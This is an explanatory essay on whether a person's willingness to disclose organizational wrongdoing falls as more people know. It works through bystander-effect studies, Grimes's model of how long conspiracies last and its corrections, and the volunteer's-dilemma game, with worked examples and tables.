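# Does an individual's willingness to disclose wrongdoing fall as more people share the secret?

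## What the question asks and how an answer can be measured

When an organization does something illegal, the number of people who know about it may affect whether any one of them discloses it. Psychologists have found since the 1960s that a person who witnesses an emergency is less likely to help when other people are there too. People who know of a crime at work may behave the same way, each leaving it to somebody else to report. But having others who know can also make it safer to speak. Which effect is stronger matters to anyone who designs oversight for secret programmes. It also matters for institutions that replace most of their staff with AI systems, because few humans would then know what the institution does.

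Suppose an official discovers that her agency is copying citizens' phone records without legal authority. The system runs automatically and the man who set it up has died, so nobody else knows. Her chance of disclosing the programme within a year is 10%, but it would be only 1% if a thousand people knew, including her. She would then be ten times less likely to disclose it. Yet if the other 999 were like her and each decided separately, the chance of the programme staying secret for the year would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

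### One person's chance and the chance that anyone speaks

Call anyone who knows of the wrongdoing and could disclose it a *knower*, whether or not he or she took part. The *per-person disclosure rate*, p(N), is the chance that one given knower discloses in a stated period when N people know. The *total disclosure probability*, P(N), is the chance that at least one of the N does. Each knower stays silent with probability 1 − p(N), so if they act independently all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p(N))^N, and

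P(N) = 1 − (1 − p(N))^N.

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), the paper that began the research on helping in groups, gives the same formula in a footnote. It defines p as the individual's probability when he thinks he is one of N observers, so p can vary with N in any way. The formula assumes only that, for a given N, each knower decides independently of the others.

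A much stronger claim is that the chance of each person who knows the secret disclosing it doesn't depend on how many others know or what they do. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) bases its model of how long conspiracies last on this *independence assumption*.

Even the weaker condition can fail. If knowers talk one another into silence, exposure is less likely than the formula implies. Differences between knowers make exposure more likely than the formula gives for their average. For example, if one of two knowers has a 20% chance of disclosing and the other has none, the chance of exposure is 20%, compared with 19% if each has the average chance of 10%.

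Writers on helping often confuse the chance that a given person helps with the chance that anyone does. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, pointed out that some textbooks define the bystander effect as a fall in the victim's chance of getting help. The term properly refers to the finding that a person is less likely to help when others are present or are believed to be. When Stalder reanalyzed an older review of the experiments, each bystander's chance of helping fell as groups grew, while the chance that somebody helped rose or stayed flat.

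### The group-size exponent

One number can summarize how fast the per-person rate falls. Write

p(N) = p(1) × N^(−a),

where a is the *group-size exponent*. If a is 0.5, each of four knowers discloses at half the lone rate, and each of a hundred at a tenth of it. The table works this through for a lone knower who has a 1% chance of disclosing in a year.

| a | One knower's chance among 1,000 | Total, 10 knowers | Total, 100 knowers | Total, 1,000 knowers |
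|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 5.6% | 16% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 3.1% | 9.5% | 27% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.00003% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

When the exponent a is 0, each person's chance of disclosing is the same whatever the size of the group, as in Grimes's model. When a is between 0 and 1, each person is less likely to disclose as the group grows, but the expected number of disclosers still rises. That number is N × p(N), or p(1) × N^(1−a), so it hardly changes with group size when a is near 1. When a is above 1, it falls as N grows, and a larger group is less likely to be exposed. A negative exponent means that each person becomes more likely to disclose as the group grows.

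The form has a precedent in psychology. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) proposed that when outsiders put pressure on a group, the members divide the pressure among themselves, so each person's effort falls as an inverse power of group size with an exponent below 1. They asked students to clap and shout as loudly as they could. Sound pressure per person averaged 3.7 dynes per square centimetre alone, 2.6 in pairs, 1.8 in fours and about 1.5 in sixes, which fits an exponent of roughly 0.5 at every size. The result makes the same form reasonable to try for disclosure, but it does not provide an estimate of the exponent, because some of the loss may have come from sound waves cancelling and shouting in a laboratory does not put anyone's career at risk.

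It is a summary device and not a law, and Darley and Latané's own data show how loosely a single exponent can fit. Their students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed that they alone could hear it, 85% reported it before the sounds stopped. With one other supposed listener 62% did, and with four others 31%. Going from one listener to two gives an exponent of 0.46; going from two to five gives 0.76. The length of the period matters too. By the six-minute cut-off every lone listener had reported and so had 62% of those who thought that four others were listening, which brings the exponent between one and five listeners down from 0.63 to 0.30. (Each condition had only 13 to 26 students, so none of these figures is precise.)

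The same data show that the dividing line is below 1 when a lone person is very likely to report. With individual rates of 85%, 62% and 31%, the formula gives the chance that somebody reports before the sounds stop as 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The total stayed flat because a lone listener was already 85% likely to act, so extra listeners could add little. For secrets, any one knower's chance of disclosing in a year is probably small, so 1 is close enough to the dividing line.

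### Why numbers might silence people

Psychologists usually name three causes of the bystander effect. The best known is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could. Darley and Latané added that blame spreads in the same way, and that a bystander who cannot see the others may assume one of them has already acted. All of this applies easily to the official in the large agency. For all she knows, someone has already gone to the inspector general, and if the programme becomes public in ten years, a thousand people will share the blame for staying silent.

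In *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives*, Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco had groups of two to eight students work on a joint test and then divide 100 points of responsibility for the result among the members. Responsibility fell in proportion to group size. If people acted in proportion to the responsibility they felt, the exponent would be 1. However, the method nearly guaranteed this result, because shares that must add up to 100 will average close to 100 divided by the number of members. The paper also describes rival theories of how responsibility falls as groups grow. In one, the largest drop comes when a second person joins the first, and each later newcomer matters less. In another, two people give up rather little responsibility, and larger groups differ little from one another.

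The shares were also uneven. An agency has people whose jobs make them more responsible. Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* mentions internal auditors and ombudsmen, whose duties may officially require them to report wrongdoing. One auditor among a thousand people who know the secret may feel almost as responsible as if she alone knew it, and her presence may let the other 999 feel less responsible.

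Another cause is pluralistic ignorance, the habit of reading other people's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Simply Psychology's *Bystander Effect In Psychology* describes an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of those sitting alone, 75% acted within six minutes. In groups of three, 62% carried on working until the end. They looked to each other for signs of alarm while all trying to look calm. The same can easily happen with wrongdoing at work, because its illegality is often a matter of interpretation. Employees who see that lawyers have approved a programme and that colleagues are working as usual may conclude that it is legal. *Empowering bystanders*, a paper on bullying in universities, describes the same misreading inside institutions.

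The remaining cause is fear of being judged (evaluation apprehension). Darley and Latané thought the students who stayed silent in their experiment were afraid of looking foolish by overreacting. An official has that fear too, and a worse one that her colleagues will think her disloyal.

These causes need not all operate at once. Stalder relays an argument that only diffusion of responsibility operates when bystanders know of one another but cannot see or talk to one another. If so, people who share a secret under those conditions should be more willing to disclose it than colleagues who discuss it openly, other things being equal. Other things are seldom equal, however, because people who talk to one another can also find allies.

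### Why numbers might embolden them

The presence of other people can make someone less likely to act, but it can also make them less afraid. *Factors influencing the performance of cardiopulmonary resuscitation by lay rescuers*, an interview study, reports both tendencies: one interviewee saw so many people around that going over seemed unnecessary, and another expected to be less scared with a friend there. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* cites a study in which people more often said they would freeze, or do nothing out of fear, when the story had a single bystander than when it had several. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled five decades of experiments and confirmed that the presence of others reduces helping overall, but less so in dangerous situations and when the bystanders were not strangers. The effect may therefore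 be weaker among colleagues who share a secret, since they are rarely strangers. But part of what bystanders offered in those experiments was physical support, which would not help someone facing dismissal or prosecution.

It also matters who the others are. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, describes a study in which women watching footage of a man attacking a woman were more willing to intervene when they were with other women and less willing when they were with men. Similarly, someone who shares a secret with a thousand people who believe in the programme may act differently from someone who shares it with a thousand who have doubts.

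Shared knowledge also makes corroboration possible, since an accuser whose colleagues saw the same files has potential witnesses. This should matter a good deal, because would-be whistleblowers care whether speaking up will work. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of United States federal employees in which about 80% put effectiveness among their two most important considerations and about 40% chose protection from retaliation.

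A leaker is also harder to identify when more people know the secret. A leak to a newspaper effectively identifies the source if only one person knew, but investigators start with a thousand suspects if a thousand did. According to Reason's *Government by Leak*, millions of American federal employees and contractors have access to classified data. Pozen (2013) reports in *The Leaky Leviathan* that the federal government had brought only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the press in the 96 years since the Espionage Act. The usual explanation is that culprits are hard to find and cases hard to bring. Pozen thinks this is incomplete and argues that senior officials tolerate leaks because they benefit from them. If so, the rarity of prosecutions is weaker evidence than it seems that sharing a secret widely protects leakers.

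### What counts as a disclosure

Sharing a secret with many others protects only those who disclose it anonymously, so the effect of numbers may depend on where a person takes the information. Near and Miceli define *whistleblowing* as disclosure by present or former members of an organization of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control, to someone who may be able to act on it. The Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada's *The Sound of Silence* calls this perhaps the most frequently used definition. It covers both an *internal report*, made to someone inside the organization, and an *external disclosure*, made to a regulator, legislator, journalist or the public. Some scholars have held that only external disclosure counts as whistleblowing. A *leak* is an unauthorized external disclosure, usually to the press and usually anonymous. Pozen distinguishes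 leaks from "plants", which officials authorize, but finds that much of what is called leaking falls between the two.

The same person may disclose wrongdoing through several channels in turn. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked on forensic science at the FBI, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about unsound methods between 1992 and 1997, but by Grimes's account the scandal became public only in 1998. A study of internal reports would count him as disclosing repeatedly from 1992, while a study of exposed secrets would count the secret as kept for about six years.

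### Who counts as a knower

Researchers also mix up how many people know of the wrongdoing, how many work in the unit where it happens, and how many took part. Grimes counted the National Security Agency's entire staff of 30,000 as knowing about the internet surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, though he acknowledged that far fewer would have known. For the FBI scandal, he counted the forensic laboratory's 500 staff, although only 28 analysts did the hair comparisons at issue. He chose high counts to get a cautious lower bound on the rate of disclosure per person.

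Substituting the number of staff for the number of knowers can create a false effect in a comparison across group sizes. Suppose one agency has ten staff and another has a thousand, but each has five knowers, all equally likely to disclose. Dividing disclosures by staff would make the expected rate in the large agency a hundred times lower. This would give an apparent exponent of 1 even though knowers in both agencies behave the same way.

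Counting only the participants gives too low a number, since it leaves out the clerk who filed the invoices. Participants may also have their own guilt to hide, so their p may differ from that of onlookers. *Counteracting deliberate ignorance of academic bullying and harassment* describes bystanders who avoid information about misconduct to escape distress and responsibility. Whether to count these bystanders among those who share the secret is partly a matter of taste.

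A knower can react only to the number of others she *believes* know. In Darley and Latané's experiment, the other listeners were tape recordings, so participants overestimated how many people were listening. In a compartmented programme, people may instead underestimate the number, with a thousand knowing the secret and each believing that only ten do. If a lone knower's chance of disclosing is 1% a year and the exponent is 0.5, each of the thousand then discloses at the rate for a group of ten, and the chance of exposure within the year is 96%. If they knew the true number, it would be 27%.

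## Models in which each knower leaks independently

Grimes wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come out long ago, because too many people would have had to keep quiet. His model uses the independence assumption, which amounts to setting the group-size exponent a to 0 before looking at any data. Newspapers and broadcasters covered the result widely. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, calls Grimes's argument perhaps the best case yet made that conspiracies tend to fail, but argues that it does not succeed.

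### How the model works

Grimes assumes that the people involved generally want to keep the secret, that a leak from any one of them is enough to expose it, and that no outsider discovers it. Leaks can be deliberate or accidental, so his p doesn't measure willingness to disclose alone. It includes the chance that an official leaves a file on a train as well as the chance that one goes to a newspaper. Accidents probably don't become rarer per person when more people know, so part of p could stay constant even if willingness fell.

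With the same yearly p for every knower, whatever the size of the group, the total disclosure probability for one year is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes then treats φ as the average number of exposures per year in a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen at random and independently of one another. The chance that the secret is out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ).

If 5,000 people know a secret and each has a 5-in-a-million chance of leaking it per year, φ is about 2.5% a year. The secret then has a 22% chance of coming out within ten years and a 71% chance within fifty.

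To find a realistic p, Grimes worked backwards from three secrets that had come out. He supposed that by the time each was exposed, its chance of exposure had reached at least 50%. Setting L to 0.5 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N).

The three cases were the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, PRISM; the FBI forensic scandal; and the Tuskegee study, in which the United States Public Health Service observed black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld treatment from them. Someone who worked for or with the institution involved exposed each one.

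| Secret | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p per year | Person-years of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10^−6 | 180,000 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10^−6 | 167,500 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10^−4 | 3,000 |

These values are low because the headcounts are high. But the 50% is a convention, and a secret can come out early by bad luck. A secret with an even chance of lasting 40 years still has a 10% chance of coming out within six. If it did, the formula would overestimate p several times over.

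Grimes used the lowest value, 4.09 × 10^−6, or about one leak per 250,000 person-years, in the rest of his analysis. He calculated that a group could keep its risk of exposure under 5% for five years with at most 2,521 people, for ten years with at most 1,257 and for a century with at most 125. He concluded that conspiracies of a thousand or more people quickly become untenable.

That conclusion depends heavily on the 5% threshold. With the same p, a thousand people have an even chance of keeping their secret for 170 years. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, points out that a group of a hundred would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. These figures apply a rate estimated on a payroll of 30,000 to groups hundreds or thousands of times smaller, which is legitimate only if p is the same at every group size. If it is, secrets held by small groups are almost perfectly safe,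 and an institution with only a few human insiders would have little to fear from them.

### Why the three cases cannot test independence

The calibration formula uses just two facts about each case, the headcount and the time to exposure. When p is small it is very nearly

p ≈ c / N, where c = −ln(1 − ln 2 / t).

The number c depends only on how long the secret lasted, and for six years it is 0.123. The PRISM and FBI laboratory secrets both lasted six years, so each estimate of p is 0.123 divided by the headcount. The headcounts differ by a factor of 60, so the estimates do too.

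Taken at face value, that is an exponent of 1, and someone who believed strongly in diffusion of responsibility could cite these two cases as support. On that reading, a lone knower in either institution would have had about a 12% chance of disclosing in a year, and adding thousands of colleagues would have reduced each person's chance proportionally, leaving the overall chance of disclosure the same.

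A defender of independence could answer that the secrets were different. PRISM was classified, so anyone who revealed it risked prison, while anyone who revealed bad science at the FBI laboratory risked their career. Perhaps the laboratory's staff were 60 times more likely to talk, and would have been just as likely to in a laboratory of 30,000. Grimes expects p to vary markedly with how deeply people are invested in the secret. This is sensible, but if each secret can have its own p, any combination of headcount and duration is compatible with independence.

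The two cases do count against the idea that p is the same for all secrets as well as all group sizes. If each of the 30,500 people had been equally likely to leak first, the chance of the first leak coming from the laboratory would have been 500 in 30,500, or 1 in 61. Yet the two secrets lasted equally long. Even this evidence is weak, because Grimes chose both cases knowing that the secrets had come out.

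More accurate headcounts would not change the exponent for this pair, because any two secrets that lasted equally long give an exponent of 1, however many people knew each one. If only 300 people knew about PRISM and only the 28 hair analysts knew about the problems at the laboratory, the estimates of p would rise to about 0.04% and 0.44% a year, but the exponent between them would still be 1.

Adding the Tuskegee study gives a different exponent for each pair of cases. It is 1.57 between the FBI laboratory and Tuskegee, and 0.02 between Tuskegee and PRISM. The second figure looks like strong support for independence, since the Tuskegee group was about a quarter the size of PRISM's and kept its secret about four times as long. A straight line fitted to all three cases on logarithmic scales gives an exponent of 1.06.

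The near-perfect agreement between Tuskegee and PRISM also depends on a choice of dates. The Tuskegee study began in 1932 and was exposed in 1972, but Grimes counted only from 1947 because he held that it became unethical when penicillin was available and the men did not get it. Hagen objects that deceiving the men about their illness was wrong from the beginning, and that in any case the question is how long a group can keep a secret. Using 40 years instead of 25 lowers Tuskegee's p to 2.6 × 10^−6, the lowest of the three. The exponent between Tuskegee and PRISM then becomes −0.30, so people in the larger group appear *more* likely to leak.

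Hagen goes further and says that the Tuskegee study alone refutes Grimes, since by Grimes's own count 6,700 people kept a secret for 40 years. But with p at 4.09 × 10^−6, the model gives a group of that size about a one in three chance of lasting 40 years. Tuskegee is therefore consistent with the equations, although it contradicts the claim that groups of a thousand quickly fail.

The choice of exponent matters little near the headcounts Grimes used but a great deal far from them. With PRISM as the starting point and everything else unchanged, the chance that at least one of ten knowers exposes a secret within a year would be 0.004% with an exponent of 0, about 0.2% with an exponent of 0.5, and 12% with an exponent of 1. For the 411,000 people he assigned to a faked moon landing, an exponent of 1 would lengthen the time to a 95% chance of exposure to 26 years.

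Grimes suggests that when secrets last, it is mainly because few people know them, not because each person is especially discreet. This conclusion also depends on the exponent, since with an exponent of 1, limiting the number of knowers would give almost no protection. He also mentions that relatively small conspiracies such as Watergate have come out quickly. Under his model, a small group that is exposed quickly must have had an unusually high p, so such examples are at least as easy to explain with a per-person rate that falls as groups grow.

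### The correction for changing groups

Grimes also considered secrets that need no upkeep, such as a single crime, where the number of knowers falls as they die. His original paper contained an error in this case, which readers found within days. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) noticed that some of the published curves for L rose and then fell. L can never fall, because it is the chance that the secret has already come out by a given date.

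The original equation mistakenly multiplied the whole elapsed time by the leak rate at the end of that time. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, gives the example of a group of 5,000 that halves every ten years. After ten years, 2,500 people remain. The equation gave the chance of exposure for a group that had contained 2,500 people all along, so it left out the extra risk from the years when the group was larger.

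Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the product tφ with the sum of the rate over time:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ dt), with the integral running from 0 to t.

For the group that halves every ten years, with p at 5 in a million, the original curve peaked at 12% after 14 years and then declined. The corrected curve keeps rising and levels off at about 30%. Correcting the equation raises the chance of exposure at every date for a shrinking group. The correction also raised the group size at which the risk for a single event passes 5%, from around 650 participants to around 1,328. The new figure applies only to the first ten years and the old one had no time limit, so the increase does not mean that secrets are safer.

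Results for groups of constant size did not change, and all of Grimes's main conclusions came from those. In the comment thread, the journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, defended the paper on this ground. Robbins replied that this left only a standard probability curve, with p drawn from three cases, one of which gave a value over 50 times higher than the others. Bauch answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a fair defence of the paper as an argument against a faked moon landing, but using the lowest p for every group does not show how p changes with N.

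In the corrected equation, independence means that, as long as the yearly risk is small, the chance of exposure depends only on p and the total person-years people have held the secret. A thousand people who know for one year are as likely to expose it as ten people who know for a century.

### A ceiling on how fast secrets can fail

The correction did not fix another problem, which affects groups of constant size. Grimes calculates φ as a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, but he uses it as the expected number of leaks per year, which can. As a result, the model can never produce more than one expected leak per year, however many people know the secret.

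The two equations therefore contradict each other for large groups. For the moon landing, φ, supposed to be the chance that at least one of 411,000 people leaks within a year, is 81%. With this φ, the second equation gives only a 56% chance of exposure after one year. Even if a leak within the year were certain, it would give 63%. For a group of any size, the chance of exposure takes at least ln 20, or 3.0, years to reach 95%. The calibration likewise gives no value of p for a secret that lasted less than about eight months.

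The inconsistency is easy to remove. If each person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p, then N people all stay silent for t years with probability (1 − p)^(Nt), and

L = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

The table compares the published times to a 95% chance of exposure with those from this formula, keeping p at 4.09 × 10^−6.

| Alleged secret | People counted | Published time | Recalculated time |
|---|---|---|---|
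| Suppressed cancer cure | 714,000 | 3.17 years | 1.0 years |
| Faked moon landing | 411,000 | 3.68 years | 1.8 years |
| Climate fraud, climate scientists only | 29,083 | 26.77 years | 25.2 years |
| Vaccine cover-up, two health agencies only | 22,000 | 34.78 years | 33.3 years |

The difference is slight for the smaller groups, but the published times for the largest are two or three times too long. The error makes secrets seem to last longer, so correcting it strengthens the case against a faked moon landing. It also means the published model does not fully apply its own assumption. Going from 411,000 people to 714,000 shortens the published time by only 14%, as if each person mattered less in a larger group, although p is the same for everyone. A reader could mistake this for a bystander effect, but it comes from measuring time in years.

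*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applies the same model to claims about the pandemic but measures time in weeks. It sets p at 7.69 × 10^−8 per week, which is 4 × 10^−6 per year divided by 52. Changing the unit raises the ceiling to one expected exposure per week, so the shortest possible time to a 95% chance of exposure is three weeks instead of three years.

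One claim was that telecommunications companies were hiding a link between 5G radio signals and the disease. Counting 2.1 million employees of ten companies, he found a 95% chance that the secret would be exposed within 20 weeks. For the same number of people, the 2016 version would have given three years, and the formula without a ceiling gives 18 weeks.

The 2021 paper also allows the number of knowers to grow. Grimes reasoned that every scientist publishing on the virus would have to join the deception, and he estimated their number by counting three new researchers for each paper published each week. A cover-up by public health bodies alone, with about 53,000 staff, would have an even chance of lasting 171 weeks. Including the researchers shortens this to 50 weeks. To test how sensitive his results were to the inputs, he varied p a hundredfold and the number of conspirators, N, from 25,000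 to a million. But he varied them separately, and did not try a p that falls as N rises.

### Whom to count and which secrets to sample

Philosophers who study conspiracy theories have criticized the model's inputs more than its equations. Dentith (2019), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, accepts that counting the whole staff of the National Security Agency was charitable when estimating p, because a high headcount lowers the estimate. But Grimes then counted NASA's entire peak workforce as knowing about a faked moon landing, which makes exposure look more certain. Dentith argues that Grimes confused the size of a conspiracy with its structure, since an organization can employ thousands of people who contribute to something without knowing what it is.

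Overcounting the knowers does not change the result if it is equally bad for PRISM and the moon landing, because under independence the result depends on N multiplied by p. If only 1% of the staff knew in each case, the true p for PRISM would be a hundred times higher and the true N for the moon landing a hundred times lower. The result does change if the proportions differ. Hagen thinks that a few hundred people might have been enough to fake the landing. With 300 knowers and the published p, the time to a 95% chance of exposure is about 2,400 years. If only 300 people knew about PRISM as well, it is 26 years. Nobody has established how many people knew in either case, and Robbins suggests that PRISM might have had only tens of knowers.

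Grimes replied to this kind of objection in 2021. He argues that a secret kept within a small compartment can't survive in science, because other researchers check and repeat the work and would have to be complicit or incompetent not to expose it. This is a reasonable answer for climate research, where tens of thousands of people work on the subject and much of the evidence is public, but it is much weaker for a cancer cure. Hagen questions why everyone at a drug company, let alone everyone at its competitors, would know if a few of its scientists found a cure and their managers buried it. Secrets in agencies and companies are usually more like the drug company's, because outsiders can't repeat an experiment to find out, for example, whether an agency is copying phone records.

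Dentith also complains that the people who exposed the three secrets were not conspirators, so the cases do not measure how often conspirators leak. Hagen concedes that they did at least work inside the institutions. For the effect of numbers on disclosure the complaint matters little, since people who took no part count as knowers too. It does make the headcount harder to estimate, because N has to include people who came across the secret in the course of other work. (Hagen adds that one leak is often not enough to expose anything, contrary to what Grimes assumes.)

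A more serious difficulty is that all three secrets came out. Nobody can count the secrets that are still being kept, so a rate estimated from exposed ones is likely to be too high. Grimes acknowledged this, but thought that his high headcounts and his choice of the lowest p more than made up for it. Ross is not persuaded, because groups that have never been caught may punish leakers more harshly or choose more carefully whom to tell. If so, their p could not be estimated from exposed secrets, however many there were. He doubts that an experiment could help, because researchers would have to threaten participants with consequences as severe as those a real leaker faces.

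The missing secrets also distort the comparison between large and small groups, which matters more here than the level of p. Suppose there are many secrets, some with 10 knowers and some with 100, and every knower has a 0.1% chance of leaking each year regardless of group size. Within 30 years, about 95% of the larger groups' secrets come out, typically after six years, but only 26% of the smaller groups' secrets do, typically after 14 years. A researcher looking back at that point never learns of the rest. Applying Grimes's formula to these typical times gives a p of about 0.11% for the larger groups, which is nearly right, and 0.51% for the smaller groups, which is five times too high. The researcher would find an exponent of about two-thirds when the true exponent is 0.

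Recent data have the same limitation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The median organization had 38,425 employees, and the median duration of the wrongdoing was three years in cases where it was continuous and had a known end. With those medians, Grimes's formula gives a p of 6.8 × 10^−6, close to his value for PRISM. The agreement means very little, because dividing by tens of thousands of employees gives a p of a few in a million for any secret that lasts a few years. Beri and Baker say they would have liked to include wrongdoing that nobody reported, but that such cases often never become public.

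### Where independence itself might fail

Ross also disputes the independence assumption directly. He first argues that a person's chance of leaking in a given year depends on how long they have already kept the secret. Someone who has kept it for twenty years is more likely to keep it for another year than someone who learned it last week, but Grimes's model assigns both the same p.

A pattern of this kind can appear even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose half of all secrets have a 20% chance of coming out each year and half have a 2% chance. The average chance in the first year is 11%. After ten years, most of the higher-risk secrets have come out, and the average among those still kept is 4%. An old secret is therefore likely to be a lower-risk one, and a constant p fitted to young secrets will overstate its chance of coming out.

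He also argues that knowers affect one another. Conspiracies usually have a hierarchy, and the people at the top can threaten those below. While they stay loyal, everyone else is more likely to keep quiet. Silence is then correlated across the group, which makes exposure less likely than the formula implies. The argument is plausible, but it does not by itself imply that p falls as the group grows. A boss can probably watch five subordinates more closely than five thousand. If so, threats would work best in small groups, and p might rise with numbers.

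Grimes did relax the assumption once. While discussing groups that lose members quickly, Grimes remarked that the survivors would probably panic and fall out with one another, especially if somebody was having the others killed. Each remaining person's chance of leaking would then go up. He modelled this by letting the number of conspirators decay while p grew at the same rate:

N(t) = N₀ × e^(−λt) and p(t) = p₀ × e^(λt).

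Multiplying N by p gives N₀ × p₀ at every date. Each time the group halves, everyone left becomes twice as likely to leak, so p is proportional to 1/N. Grimes had therefore used a group-size exponent of 1, though he did not describe it that way.

His example was a group of 5,000 that halves every five years, leaving about five people after 50 years. With the corrected equation and his lowest value of p, the chance of exposure over those 50 years is 14% if p stays constant. If p rises as he proposed, the chance is 64%, the same as if all 5,000 had stayed, because even the last five people together are as likely to expose the secret in a given year as the original 5,000 were.

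He had no data on how p changes and chose the form of the increase for illustration. He also attributed the increase to panic as colleagues vanish, so his reasoning doesn't imply a higher p for a group that had always had only five members. A group that shrinks through retirement might not panic either.

Grimes left the motives and interactions of individual conspirators to future work, for which he proposed agent-based models. In these simulations, each person has their own traits and responds to the others according to set rules. His 2021 paper still used a constant p.

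## Models in which knowers take account of one another

Grimes's model leaves out the possibility that people stay silent because somebody else may speak. Game theorists study this with the *volunteer's dilemma*, a game in which everyone benefits if one person makes a sacrifice, so each player prefers that another does it. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) analysed the game and linked it to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had described. His version implies a group-size exponent of about 1. But it makes assumptions about the players that are rarely true of people who share a secret, and dropping them can change the exponent a great deal.

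### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose N officials know that their agency is copying phone records, and all of them want it to stop. If at least one discloses, the copying stops and every official gains a benefit b. Anyone who discloses also suffers a loss c, smaller than b, such as a damaged career. They all decide at the same time, without talking to one another.

A lone official always discloses, because speaking gains her b − c and silence gains her nothing. An official with colleagues would prefer that one of them disclose. She would keep quiet if she were sure another would speak, and she would speak if she were sure none would. Identical officials who cannot coordinate therefore each stay silent with the same probability q, at which speaking and silence are equally good. Game theorists call this a symmetric mixed equilibrium.

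Speaking is worth b − c whatever the others do. Silence is worth b unless the other N − 1 officials are all silent too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Silence is therefore worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)), and setting the two equal gives

q^(N−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

Each person stays silent with probability q, so the per-person disclosure rate p(N) is 1 − q. All N stay silent with probability q^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table assumes that the cost c is half the benefit b.

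| Knowers | Chance that a given one discloses | Chance that anyone does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 16% | 58% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 50% |

The second column falls because of free riding. More surprisingly, the third falls too. An official is *pivotal* if the copying will continue unless she speaks, which here means everyone else is silent. In equilibrium, the chance of being pivotal must equal c/b, however many officials there are. The chance that all of them are silent is c/b multiplied by her own chance of silence, which approaches 1 as the group grows. The total disclosure probability therefore falls toward 1 − c/b.

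For large N, the per-person rate is close to ln(b/c) / (N − 1), so the exponent approaches 1. In the table, the exponent is 1.0 between one knower and two, 1.25 between two and five, and 1.08 between five and twenty.

Willingness to disclose can fall much more steeply from one knower to two. If the cost is 90% of the benefit, a lone official still always discloses, but each of two officials does so with a probability of only 10%, an exponent of 3.3. The chance that at least one of them discloses is 19%, and adding more officials never lowers it below 10%. In this model, when the cost is high relative to the benefit, going from one knower to two matters far more than going from ten to a thousand.

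The game also has equilibria in which one particular person always speaks and the others never do. The probability that someone speaks is then 100% at every group size, and the average probability per person is 1/N. These equilibria are unlikely among strangers, who have no way to agree on who should speak, but colleagues may all expect the internal auditor to do it.

*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) notes that experiments support the prediction that each person volunteers less in a larger group, but usually do not find that larger groups do worse overall. The game is therefore probably inaccurate in some way, even for students in a laboratory.

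### What the game assumes

The game assumes that everybody knows N, that each person would lose the same amount by speaking, that each person decides only once, and that one disclosure is enough. It also assumes that every knower wants the disclosure but would prefer someone else to make it.

An official in a compartmented programme may not know whether anyone else knows the secret. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that she is the only one. She would then get the benefit of disclosure at most 40% of the time by staying silent, but always get it by speaking, minus a cost equal to half its value, so she should speak whatever any colleagues do. More generally, a knower speaks whenever she thinks her chance of being the only one is greater than c/b, the cost of speaking divided by the benefit. Compartmentalizing a secret limits how much any one leaker can reveal, but it may also make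 knowers less able to assume that somebody else will act.

Costs are rarely equal either. An official near retirement has less to lose than one with a young family. If everyone knows everyone else's costs, the mixed equilibrium implausibly makes the person with more to lose more likely to speak. If two knowers have costs of 20% and 80% of the benefit, the first must stay silent 80% of the time to keep the second indifferent between speaking and staying silent, and the second must stay silent only 20% of the time to keep the first indifferent. The second is then four times as likely to speak. It would be more natural for the one with little to lose to speak and the other to rely on that.

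Usually people know only their own costs. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, show that in this case the chance that somebody acts may rise over some group sizes and fall over others. If each official's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to a hundred times the benefit, a lone official discloses with a probability of 1%, which is more realistic for a secret than 100%. In a group, she speaks only if her cost is less than the benefit multiplied by the chance that all the others stay silent. In equilibrium, each official's chance of speaking is 0.92% among ten knowers, 0.57% among a hundred and 0.17% among a thousand, but the chance that anyone speaks rises from 1% for a lone knower to 9%, 43% and 83%.

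The exponent in this example is 0.04 between one and ten knowers, 0.21 between ten and a hundred, and 0.51 between a hundred and a thousand. It starts near zero because an official can free ride only on colleagues she expects to speak, and she expects almost none to when ten people know and each is very unlikely to talk.

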